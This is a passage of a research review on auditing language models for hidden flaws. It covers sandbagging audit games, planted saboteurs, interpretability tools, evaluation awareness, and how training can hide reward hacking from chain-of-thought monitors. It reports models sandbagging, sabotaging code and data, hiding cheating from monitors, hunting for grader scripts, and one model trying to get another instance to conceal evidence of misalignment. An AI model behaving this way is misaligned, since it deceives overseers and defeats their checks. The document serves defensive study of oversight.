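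After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers. The only model it was confident enough to recommend for deployment was the other sandbagger. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team was also allowed to fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed before, because training on a single correct answer greatly improved that model's scores. But it became less suspicious of the other sandbagger and missed it. The team had run out of time to try the same method on the task where that model was underperforming.

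Later analysis showed that one correct example from the right task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same example sometimes improved benign models too, so this method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Sandbaggers trained to imitate a real, weaker model were harder to detect than those that learned from a model told to underperform. The game had only five models and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable error rates. The red team was also trying to win, which makes the game closer to auditing a dishonest developer than to finding a flaw that arose by accident.

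*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that went much better. The five targets were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not been trained to conceal it. Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results. He classified all five models correctly within two hours.

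Petri's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, which had learned from examples written by a model told to do as much damage as possible. The other two had learned from examples written by a model told to be subtle. Their transcripts also contained clear sabotage, but the average scores obscured it, and the researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. All five models misbehaved more than the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

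Treutlein and colleagues warn that some of their evidence may depend on how the behaviour was trained in. They got incriminating statements by choosing the opening words of a model's reply and by reading its reasoning. This may work only on models trained on documents about their behaviour, or on the answers of a model with secret instructions. They doubt that the audit's success depended on the training method, however, because the researcher also found open sabotage by all three models.

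### Planted and naturally occurring behaviours

The main objection to this evidence is that developers do not normally create a flaw by training on thousands of examples of it. Real flaws, such as the credential guessing that Anthropic traced to a few faulty RL environments, tend to be side effects of much broader training. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real flaws, since narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in the activations that reveal the subject of the training. They may also be harder to find, because researchers train many of these models to resist questioning, and a model with an accidental flaw would not have had that training. An auditor therefore can't treat success rates on planted behaviours as an upper or lower limit on success rates for real flaws.

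Some evidence suggests that models directly trained to have a hidden behaviour are too easy to audit. Szablewski and colleagues built a more realistic version of each planted behaviour by changing part of the data in a base model's original DPO stage, instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. They tested these models with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle pointed to the right behaviour in 10.8% of cases on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models and 16.3% for students that had learned a behaviour only from another model's answers.

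Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that SFT often made models worse at ordinary tasks, and that DPO did less harm. They also audited 163 models with planted biases about patients' race, sex or age. Among models biased by race, a white-box tool recovered more about the bias from those that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but among models biased by sex, it recovered less from those that had kept more of their general chat ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a less damaged, more realistic model is not always harder to audit.

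In AuditBench, a mistake in the KTO data caused some models to continue past the end of their replies and write the user's next message. The researchers noticed this in a fifth of the transcripts they checked, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

The researchers who build these models largely accept the objection. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but values them because an audit can be scored against a known answer. With a natural flaw, nobody can count what the auditor missed. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which training method produces models most like future ones, so they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways. This is reasonable, but the planted models could still all differ from natural ones in the same way.

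Researchers can partly check this with flaws that others have already found in ordinary models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small fraction p of the trainable parameters change. They then compute

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them),

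where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, a small change should be enough to bring it out, and R should be higher than for a behaviour it lacks.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3-14B. These models had been trained on conversations and then with KTO, the combination that was hardest for AuditBench's agent to audit on Llama. However, the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly. They also tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Others had discovered this through a large search for prompts, which found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

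This is encouraging, because nobody had planted the behaviour. But the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Natural test cases are also a biased sample, because they include only flaws that someone has already found.

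## What do interpretability tools assume about architecture and earlier checkpoints?

White-box tools did little to help AuditBench's agent on most of the benchmark's models, and they also depend on guesses about training. An auditor who compares activations needs an earlier checkpoint. Sparse autoencoders, probes and activation oracles are all trained on a particular model and body of text, and they may fail on a target that differs too much from that model or text.

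### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject changes its activations even on text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed

δⱼ = average of ( h_ft,ⱼ − h_ref,ⱼ ),

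where h_ft,ⱼ and h_ref,ⱼ are the activations of the fine-tuned model and the reference model at the middle layer.

The researchers interpreted δ in two main ways. They inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words became likely, and they steered the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the likely words included "culinary". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

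The team then gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 models with planted behaviours had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

| What the agent had | Models for which it found the broad aim | Models for which it also found much of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
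| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To check this, they replaced the activations' component along δ with the reference model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them.

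If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added unrelated web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and after adding 40,000, the agent no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no trace. An auditor of a commercial model should therefore expect much less than 91%.

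The added text also made some models learn the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for such differences in how strongly models learned and found no consistent effect from mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

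A different measurement can also pick up a trace that activation differences miss. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits that two models give to every token v in the vocabulary,

Δ(v) = z_ft(v) − z_ref(v).

One method lists the 100 tokens with the largest logit increases between the two models at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then counts how often each token makes the list. It found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every tested mixture of fine-tuning and unrelated data, including those with twice as much unrelated data. It needs the logits of both models and a shared tokeniser, but no activations.

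Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on the open replication of Anthropic's auditing-game model. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 planted biases, and included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The researchers already had the list of biases when they made these matches. An auditor without the list who saw "Kotlin" would know only that it was worth asking the model about Kotlin. The choice of text also mattered, because a bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

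### When the earlier checkpoint is missing or wrong

With the wrong reference model, the measured difference also includes effects unrelated to the training stage under study. The same problem arises when recovering a reward or looking for a teacher. These extra effects can be harmless if the stage itself changed the activations enough. Minder and colleagues repeated their test with the pretrained model as the reference instead of the chat model, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before for five sets of false facts in two models. Szablewski and colleagues tried a "sibling" as the reference, a checkpoint that had been through the normal version of the same DPO stage but was not an ancestor of the target. Results from activation oracles and steering were often similar to those with the true ancestor, but results from the logit lens, which translates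 activations directly into words, differed widely.

A reference from too late in training is more dangerous. If it already has the behaviour, the behaviour won't appear in the comparison, just as DeepSeek-R1's influence didn't when the reference was a model already distilled from R1. The remedy is again to repeat the comparison with each available ancestor.

Even an ideal reference model may not be enough for an auditor to identify a harmful model. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which auditors received two similar models, one trained only on harmless data and the other partly on harmful data, and had to identify the harmful one. The methods that worked on language models needed some hint about the harmful behaviour.

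Without a related checkpoint, subtracting one model from another is meaningless, because models that started from different random weights have no common coordinates. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model and let both use the rest. They trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One feature reserved for Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and steering with it changed the model's answers on topics that are sensitive in China. A feature reserved for Llama represented American exceptionalism.

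In a synthetic test with known answers, this design found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. A crosscoder also can't isolate the effect of a training stage. If both developers had rewarded flattery, it might not appear among the differences.

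An auditor with only API access can compare two models' answers instead. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models and had a language model list the differences between the answers, group them and summarise each group. They compared this with a method that feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model fitted with a sparse autoencoder. Neither method uses the internals of the models under audit, so the study doesn't test how black-box comparison would perform against methods based on activation differences.

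The two methods were about equally accurate. Both found that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave risky financial advice, but only the simpler one detected that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Both also found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. An API auditor can therefore use a service's previous version as a reference while it remains available. But both methods missed a Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman, because the model never stated this in its answers to the prompts.

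### Moving a sparse autoencoder to another model

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) + c ),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The offsets b and c are learned, and each column of W_dec is a feature. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible, so the dictionary is fitted to the model and text that supplied the activations. Researchers then name the features, usually by looking at the text that activates them.

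In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text increased the reconstruction error by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching to the chat model's activations. Reconstruction worsened very little for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to conversations in those models' pretraining data.

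Transfer can also fail completely. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that autoencoders trained on the base model worked on the chat model for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen 1.5 model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights were unusually far from its base weights. Even in the successful cases, the autoencoders couldn't reconstruct extremely large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. For Mistral, training the autoencoder on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations fixed this, compared with 800 million for a new autoencoder. An auditor can detect these failures by measuring the reconstruction error on the target model, without knowing how it was trained.

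An autoencoder can have a low average error and still miss a concept. Many chat models have a "refusal direction", a direction in activation space that controls whether they decline a request. According to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, autoencoders trained on a Qwen chat model's activations could not express this direction with a few features when the text came from the web, but did much better when it came from chat data. Both kinds were trained on the model being studied, so the choice of text alone caused the problem. The gap was smaller for a Gemma model in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where reconstructions of the direction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.86 with the base autoencoder and 0.98 after further training on chat data.

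Galichin and colleagues then asked whether the features that matter are the same in both models. Using one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features were on both lists. They built a refusal direction from each list and tested it on the chat model:

| Where the researchers picked the features | Cosine similarity to the true refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
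|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

An auditor can often start with an autoencoder trained on the target's base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, applied one from GPT-4o's base model to post-trained versions. But the auditor should choose which features to watch by running the target, because a list chosen on the base model may not carry over.

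### Probes and the examples behind them

A probe is a small classifier on a model's activations, often just

p = σ( w · h + b ),

where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the offset b. To build a probe for dishonesty, an auditor collects honest and dishonest answers, records the activations and fits w and b to separate them. The auditor needs no earlier checkpoint, but does need examples that resemble what the target will do.

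The probe may learn something other than dishonesty that separates the two groups. If all the dishonest answers come from role-play, it may detect role-play. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested probes that detect whether a model can answer a question. Within one dataset, the probes beat individual autoencoder features, but their performance on other datasets varied sharply. The autoencoder features also transferred inconsistently, so they were not a safe replacement for the probes.

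Fine-tuning can cause a different kind of error. Minder and colleagues found that it can shift activations on all kinds of text in roughly the same direction, δ. A probe trained before the shift then gives

w · (h + δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · δ,

so every score moves by the same amount. Suppose that honest answers used to score −1 and dishonest ones +1, with the threshold at 0. If w · δ is 1.5, they now score 0.5 and 2.5, and the probe flags every answer as dishonest. It still ranks them correctly, so an auditor could fix the threshold with a few answers from the target that are known to be honest. This would not help a probe that had learned to detect role-play.

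### Activation oracles

An auditor can ask an activation oracle about the target's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of an instruction-tuned model. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

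h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives v the same length as h. The oracle's training data contains about a million examples, which include questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involve predicting nearby words from activations.

Since the oracle treats v as one of its own activations, it needs to use much the same coordinates as the target. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the instruction-tuned model that the targets were fine-tuned from, then used it on the targets without retraining it. They note that others have used one model to read another's activations, but that models explain their own computations better.

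An auditor who can't identify the target's ancestor could build an oracle from the target. Training an oracle took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model. But an oracle that starts from the target's weights might inherit a tendency to conceal the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

The oracles worked reasonably well on fine-tuned models, although they had never trained on activations from one. On models that hid a secret word, they named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. They matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. One task used a family of Gemma models that assume the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues' methods had missed this assumption in the same family. An oracle trained on a single dataset identified the assumed gender 91% of the time with the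 best learning rate, but only 65% with the next best. Guessing would give 50%, and the auditor had to think to ask about gender. More varied training data generally improved the oracles.

Oracles often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. They can also answer by reconstructing the text that produced an activation, which tells the auditor nothing beyond what the text contains. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers given by at least eight samples, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced such an answer. The auditor would therefore get a correct answer about 18% of the time and usually no answer. Agreement also wouldn't expose a mistake that the oracle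 makes every time.

Bauer and colleagues also found that extra training on narrow tasks did not make an oracle better than simple probes, so an auditor with good labelled examples may not need an oracle.

Oracles can read either a single model's activations or the difference δ between two models. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results with differences. For the planted preference for Italian food, oracles that read differences did far better with some training methods than with others, while oracles that read the target model alone did about equally well with all of them. An auditor without a reference model therefore can't rely on published results that used one.

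### Experts, rounded weights and reasoning without text

Most of these experiments used ordinary dense Transformers. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward networks, called experts, but it still has one activation vector per token between layers, so tools that read this vector can work as before. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, with a dense model and found a feature that controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. This is only one example, but it shows that such a comparison is possible with a mixture-of-experts model.

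Tools that read individual hidden units are harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Most experts are inactive on any given token, so there may be few examples from each one to train an autoencoder or probe. Differences between checkpoints are also harder to interpret. Fine-tuning can change which experts process a token, so a large difference in activations may come from a small change in routing.

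There is little direct evidence on quantised weights, but if the target has rounded weights and the reference does not, the difference between them probably includes the effect of rounding. Averaging over 10,000 texts won't necessarily remove this effect, because the rounding errors in the weights are the same for every text. The auditor can round the reference in the same way, or compare rounded and unrounded copies of a known model to see how large the effect is. Autoencoders and probes need a similar check on the rounded model.

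Models that reason in activations would be a much bigger change. Such a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of writing out its reasoning, so the auditor has no chain of thought to read. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable here but have not tested this. Their training method would need a substitute for the missing text, because it had a language model split a written chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part, which the oracle then answered from the activations of the first. Comparing checkpoints would also be difficult. Two models can process the same web page token by token, but their unwritten reasoning steps need not correspond.

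### The best case for looking inside

White-box access matters most when a model's answers and written reasoning do not reveal what the auditor needs to know. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found unspoken awareness in 6.5%. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed most cases of evaluation awareness.

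Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it has an interest in deeper access. Nobody can check the 6.5% against a known answer. The evidence from interventions is stronger. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The suppression could also have disturbed the models in other ways. An auditor can test for this by making changes of the same size in unrelated directions and seeing whether misbehaviour increases just as much.

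Changing a direction in the target model's activations tests that model directly. The auditor may have found the direction with an autoencoder from the wrong checkpoint or a probe trained on poor examples. If changing it reliably changes the behaviour and control changes do not, the result still holds, however the developer trained the model.

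## What if the model was trained on the very signs the auditor reads?

Most audits do not intervene on a model's activations. The auditor looks for signs of a flaw, such as a stated plan to cheat or misconduct in a test, and takes their absence as reassuring. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is sound by

P(clean | sound) / P(clean | flawed).

If a sound model looks clean 95% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is sound by about 3.2. But if the developer trained on the sign itself, for example by penalising stated plans to cheat, a flawed model might look clean 90% of the time. A clean result would then multiply the odds by only about 1.06, so it would be almost no evidence that the model is sound.

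An outsider usually can't tell which case applies. If both are equally likely, a flawed model looks clean 60% of the time, so a clean result favors a sound model by a factor of about 1.6. A bad result keeps much more of its value as evidence, since a sound model would still rarely write out a plan to cheat.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

OpenAI demonstrated the problem in 2025 while training a reasoning model on coding tasks. GPT-4o, used as a monitor, was much better at catching reward hacking when it read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then penalised reasoning that stated an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed the cheating.

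Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for finishing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In a simple version, finishing earns R and a detected violation costs P. The agent finishes with probability a if it breaks the rule and b if it obeys, and the monitor catches a violation with probability q. Breaking the rule pays better on average when

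aR − qP > bR, or q < (a − b)R / P.

With a = 0.9, b = 0.3, R = 1 and P = 3, cheating earns a higher average reward than following the rules whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. Training can raise the average reward by making violations rarer or by making them harder to catch. If the monitor reads the model's reasoning, the model can make violations harder to catch by leaving its plan to cheat out of that reasoning.

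### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the results are not about Argon itself. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

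To see how this would have looked to an auditor who knew nothing of the penalty, assume that the number of hacks also rose by 26%:

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model cheated more, and the number of hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. But an auditor who counted the hacks it did mention would have found 80 instead of 89 and concluded that it cheated slightly less. An auditor who searched for hacking-related terms would have reported a far bigger improvement, probably because the model also used fewer of these terms when it did mention a hack.

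In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. There was only one small run of each kind, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It matters just as much to an auditor that the penalty was accidental, because until someone noticed the mistake, the developer could have sincerely said that no such penalty existed.

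### Good conduct in tests

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble an audit, or with graders whose preferences the model has learned. This lowers the rate of misconduct on those tasks, but it may not improve behavior in ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. Baum argues that models can learn to respect safety rules in contexts that look like alignment training but not in others.

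Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share u of the tasks it takes to be real and a share v of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the auditor's tests, the auditor measures a misconduct rate of

m = av + (1 − a)u.

Suppose the model never shows the behaviour in tests it recognises (v = 0), and the measured rate is 2%. The rate in real use is then 2% if the model recognises none of the tests, and 20% if it recognises 90% of them. The auditor therefore needs to know the share of tests the model recognises (a), and the model's written reasoning gives only a partial estimate of it.

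That estimate can change a lot during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo Research's head (Hobbhahn, 2025), describes joint work with OpenAI on two checkpoints from one large RL run. The early checkpoint showed awareness of being evaluated in 2% of cases and the late one in 20.6%. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its files for its grading script, trying names such as "grader.py".

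The researchers then edited the models' reasoning to see whether this awareness affected behaviour. Covert misconduct increased when they removed passages about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely, and Hobbhahn suggests that deleting the visible passages may leave unwritten awareness in place. For the same reason, an auditor can't discard the 20% of transcripts that mention a test and trust the other 80%. Anthropic's probes, for instance, detected much more awareness in Claude Mythos Preview than the model put into words.

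In a short training run meant to reduce scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend), the researchers also tried filtering out every example that mentioned evaluation, but the model's awareness of being evaluated still rose.

A model's awareness of being tested has already limited an outside audit. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research tested early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence about its alignment.

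### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

A model can also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking, whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late training checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number, next to stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

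Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how far its behaviour follows. They take two copies of a model and fine-tune each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

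grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions rather than for-loops, and rate₂ is the same figure for the second copy. If the rates were 80% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the grader's opponent would have a negative gap.

The opposing authority is there to rule out other explanations. A model that had read only about the grader's taste might write list comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them too, or because it had just read a lot about them. In the contrastive version, both copies read about both styles, and following the grader means going against the opposing authority.

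Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them stayed close to zero, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late checkpoint's. An auditor who tested only the late checkpoint, in a setting where it expected a reward for honesty, could easily have mistaken it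 for an honest model.

The researchers also checked the method on models with known tendencies:

- Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. Its grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.
- A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had trained in the same way changed far less, which matched Redwood's own view that it had picked up the habit less strongly.
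- Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

These results are good, but the last three models learned their tendency through SFT, which may make it easier to measure than a tendency learned over a long RL run. The unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap does not prove that training was unusual. An auditor would have to compare the gap with those of other models or an earlier checkpoint.

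### How reasoning changes without a penalty

A developer can shape a model's reasoning without ever grading that reasoning. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how this might happen during post-training. A developer who notices reward hacking or alarming reasoning has two main options. The first is to repair the faulty grader and restart from a checkpoint before the trouble began, which removes the cause. The second is to add training examples of better behaviour, which may remove only the visible signs of the problem. Apollo Research argues that repeatedly training on nicer-looking reasoning in response to bad reasoning becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought. It proposes that outsiders review these decisions, since each can be reasonable on its own.

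Repeated testing has a similar effect even if the developer never trains on a test. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, criticises a process in which a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to steer training, and releases a snapshot that passes most of them. Suppose that a flawed snapshot has a 20% chance of passing. If ten such snapshots passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass is

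1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Snapshots from one run are usually very similar, so the real figure would be lower. But the changes from one snapshot to the next reduce that similarity and also make a pass more likely. An outside auditor who sees only the released snapshot doesn't know how many came before it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more generally that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

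Filtering the training data may also leave the behaviour in place. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. They studied traits such as confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers got rid of these two traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. The traits had largely come from the original teacher, in ways the filter couldn't detect. An auditor who inspected the filtered data might therefore find nothing wrong.

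Even a standard part of RL, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, can make a model's reasoning less candid. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Black and colleagues (2026) trained open models in environments that allowed reward hacking. When training included this penalty, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

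One possible explanation is that ideal training with this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response, including its reasoning, by exp(r/β), so two responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model was more likely to precede a given hack with an innocent explanation than with an open plan to cheat, the trained model will be too. The penalty is not designed to hide anything, and a developer that used it could truthfully say it had not trained against the chain of thought.

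Baum argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning in the same indirect way. If a model talks itself into an exception to a rule and then earns more reward, training reinforces the whole response, including the excuse. Text written by other models may contribute too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that both RL and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its own reasoning.

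### What METR asked developers

Since these pressures are hard to see from outside, some auditors ask developers about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR (2025) more confident that its results on the model's capabilities and on monitoring were not misleading. The published report leaves out the checklist's wording, so the public can't tell exactly what OpenAI assured METR of. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation online, says the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

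Suppose that, in the earlier example, a developer's assurance lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that training targeted the sign from 50% to 10%. The auditor would then expect a flawed model to look clean 36% of the time, and a clean result would raise the odds that the model is sound by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.6. How much the auditor should lower the estimate depends on how well the developer knows its own training and how much the assurance covers. A promise that no reward was based on the reasoning would not cover repeated fixes, the choice among snapshots or the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

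METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on such answers. For this test, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

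METR (2026) nevertheless took the open misconduct as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems. One reason was that OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought, so the model had been under less pressure to conceal its intentions. Another was that OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model extensively and shared incidents with METR. If OpenAI had trained against the chain of thought, the open misconduct would be much less reassuring, because the model might have learned to hide other misconduct.

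METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, so a model that shows fewer faults might just be better at hiding them. METR considers it impossible to check for this in an ordinary pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

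In other cases, outsiders have had even less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but could not check its account of the training. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to examine both a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make with confidence, the first being that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.

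### Can an outside test detect such training?

An auditor can test whether a model is able to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduces CoT-Control, a benchmark of how well models can shape their written reasoning on request. Scores were low across the leading models, which is mildly reassuring, since a model with little control over its reasoning should find it hard to keep a plan out of it. Cheng reports much stronger control in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nobody had noticed at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score shows that a model could disguise its reasoning, but not that it does so or that the developer trained it to.

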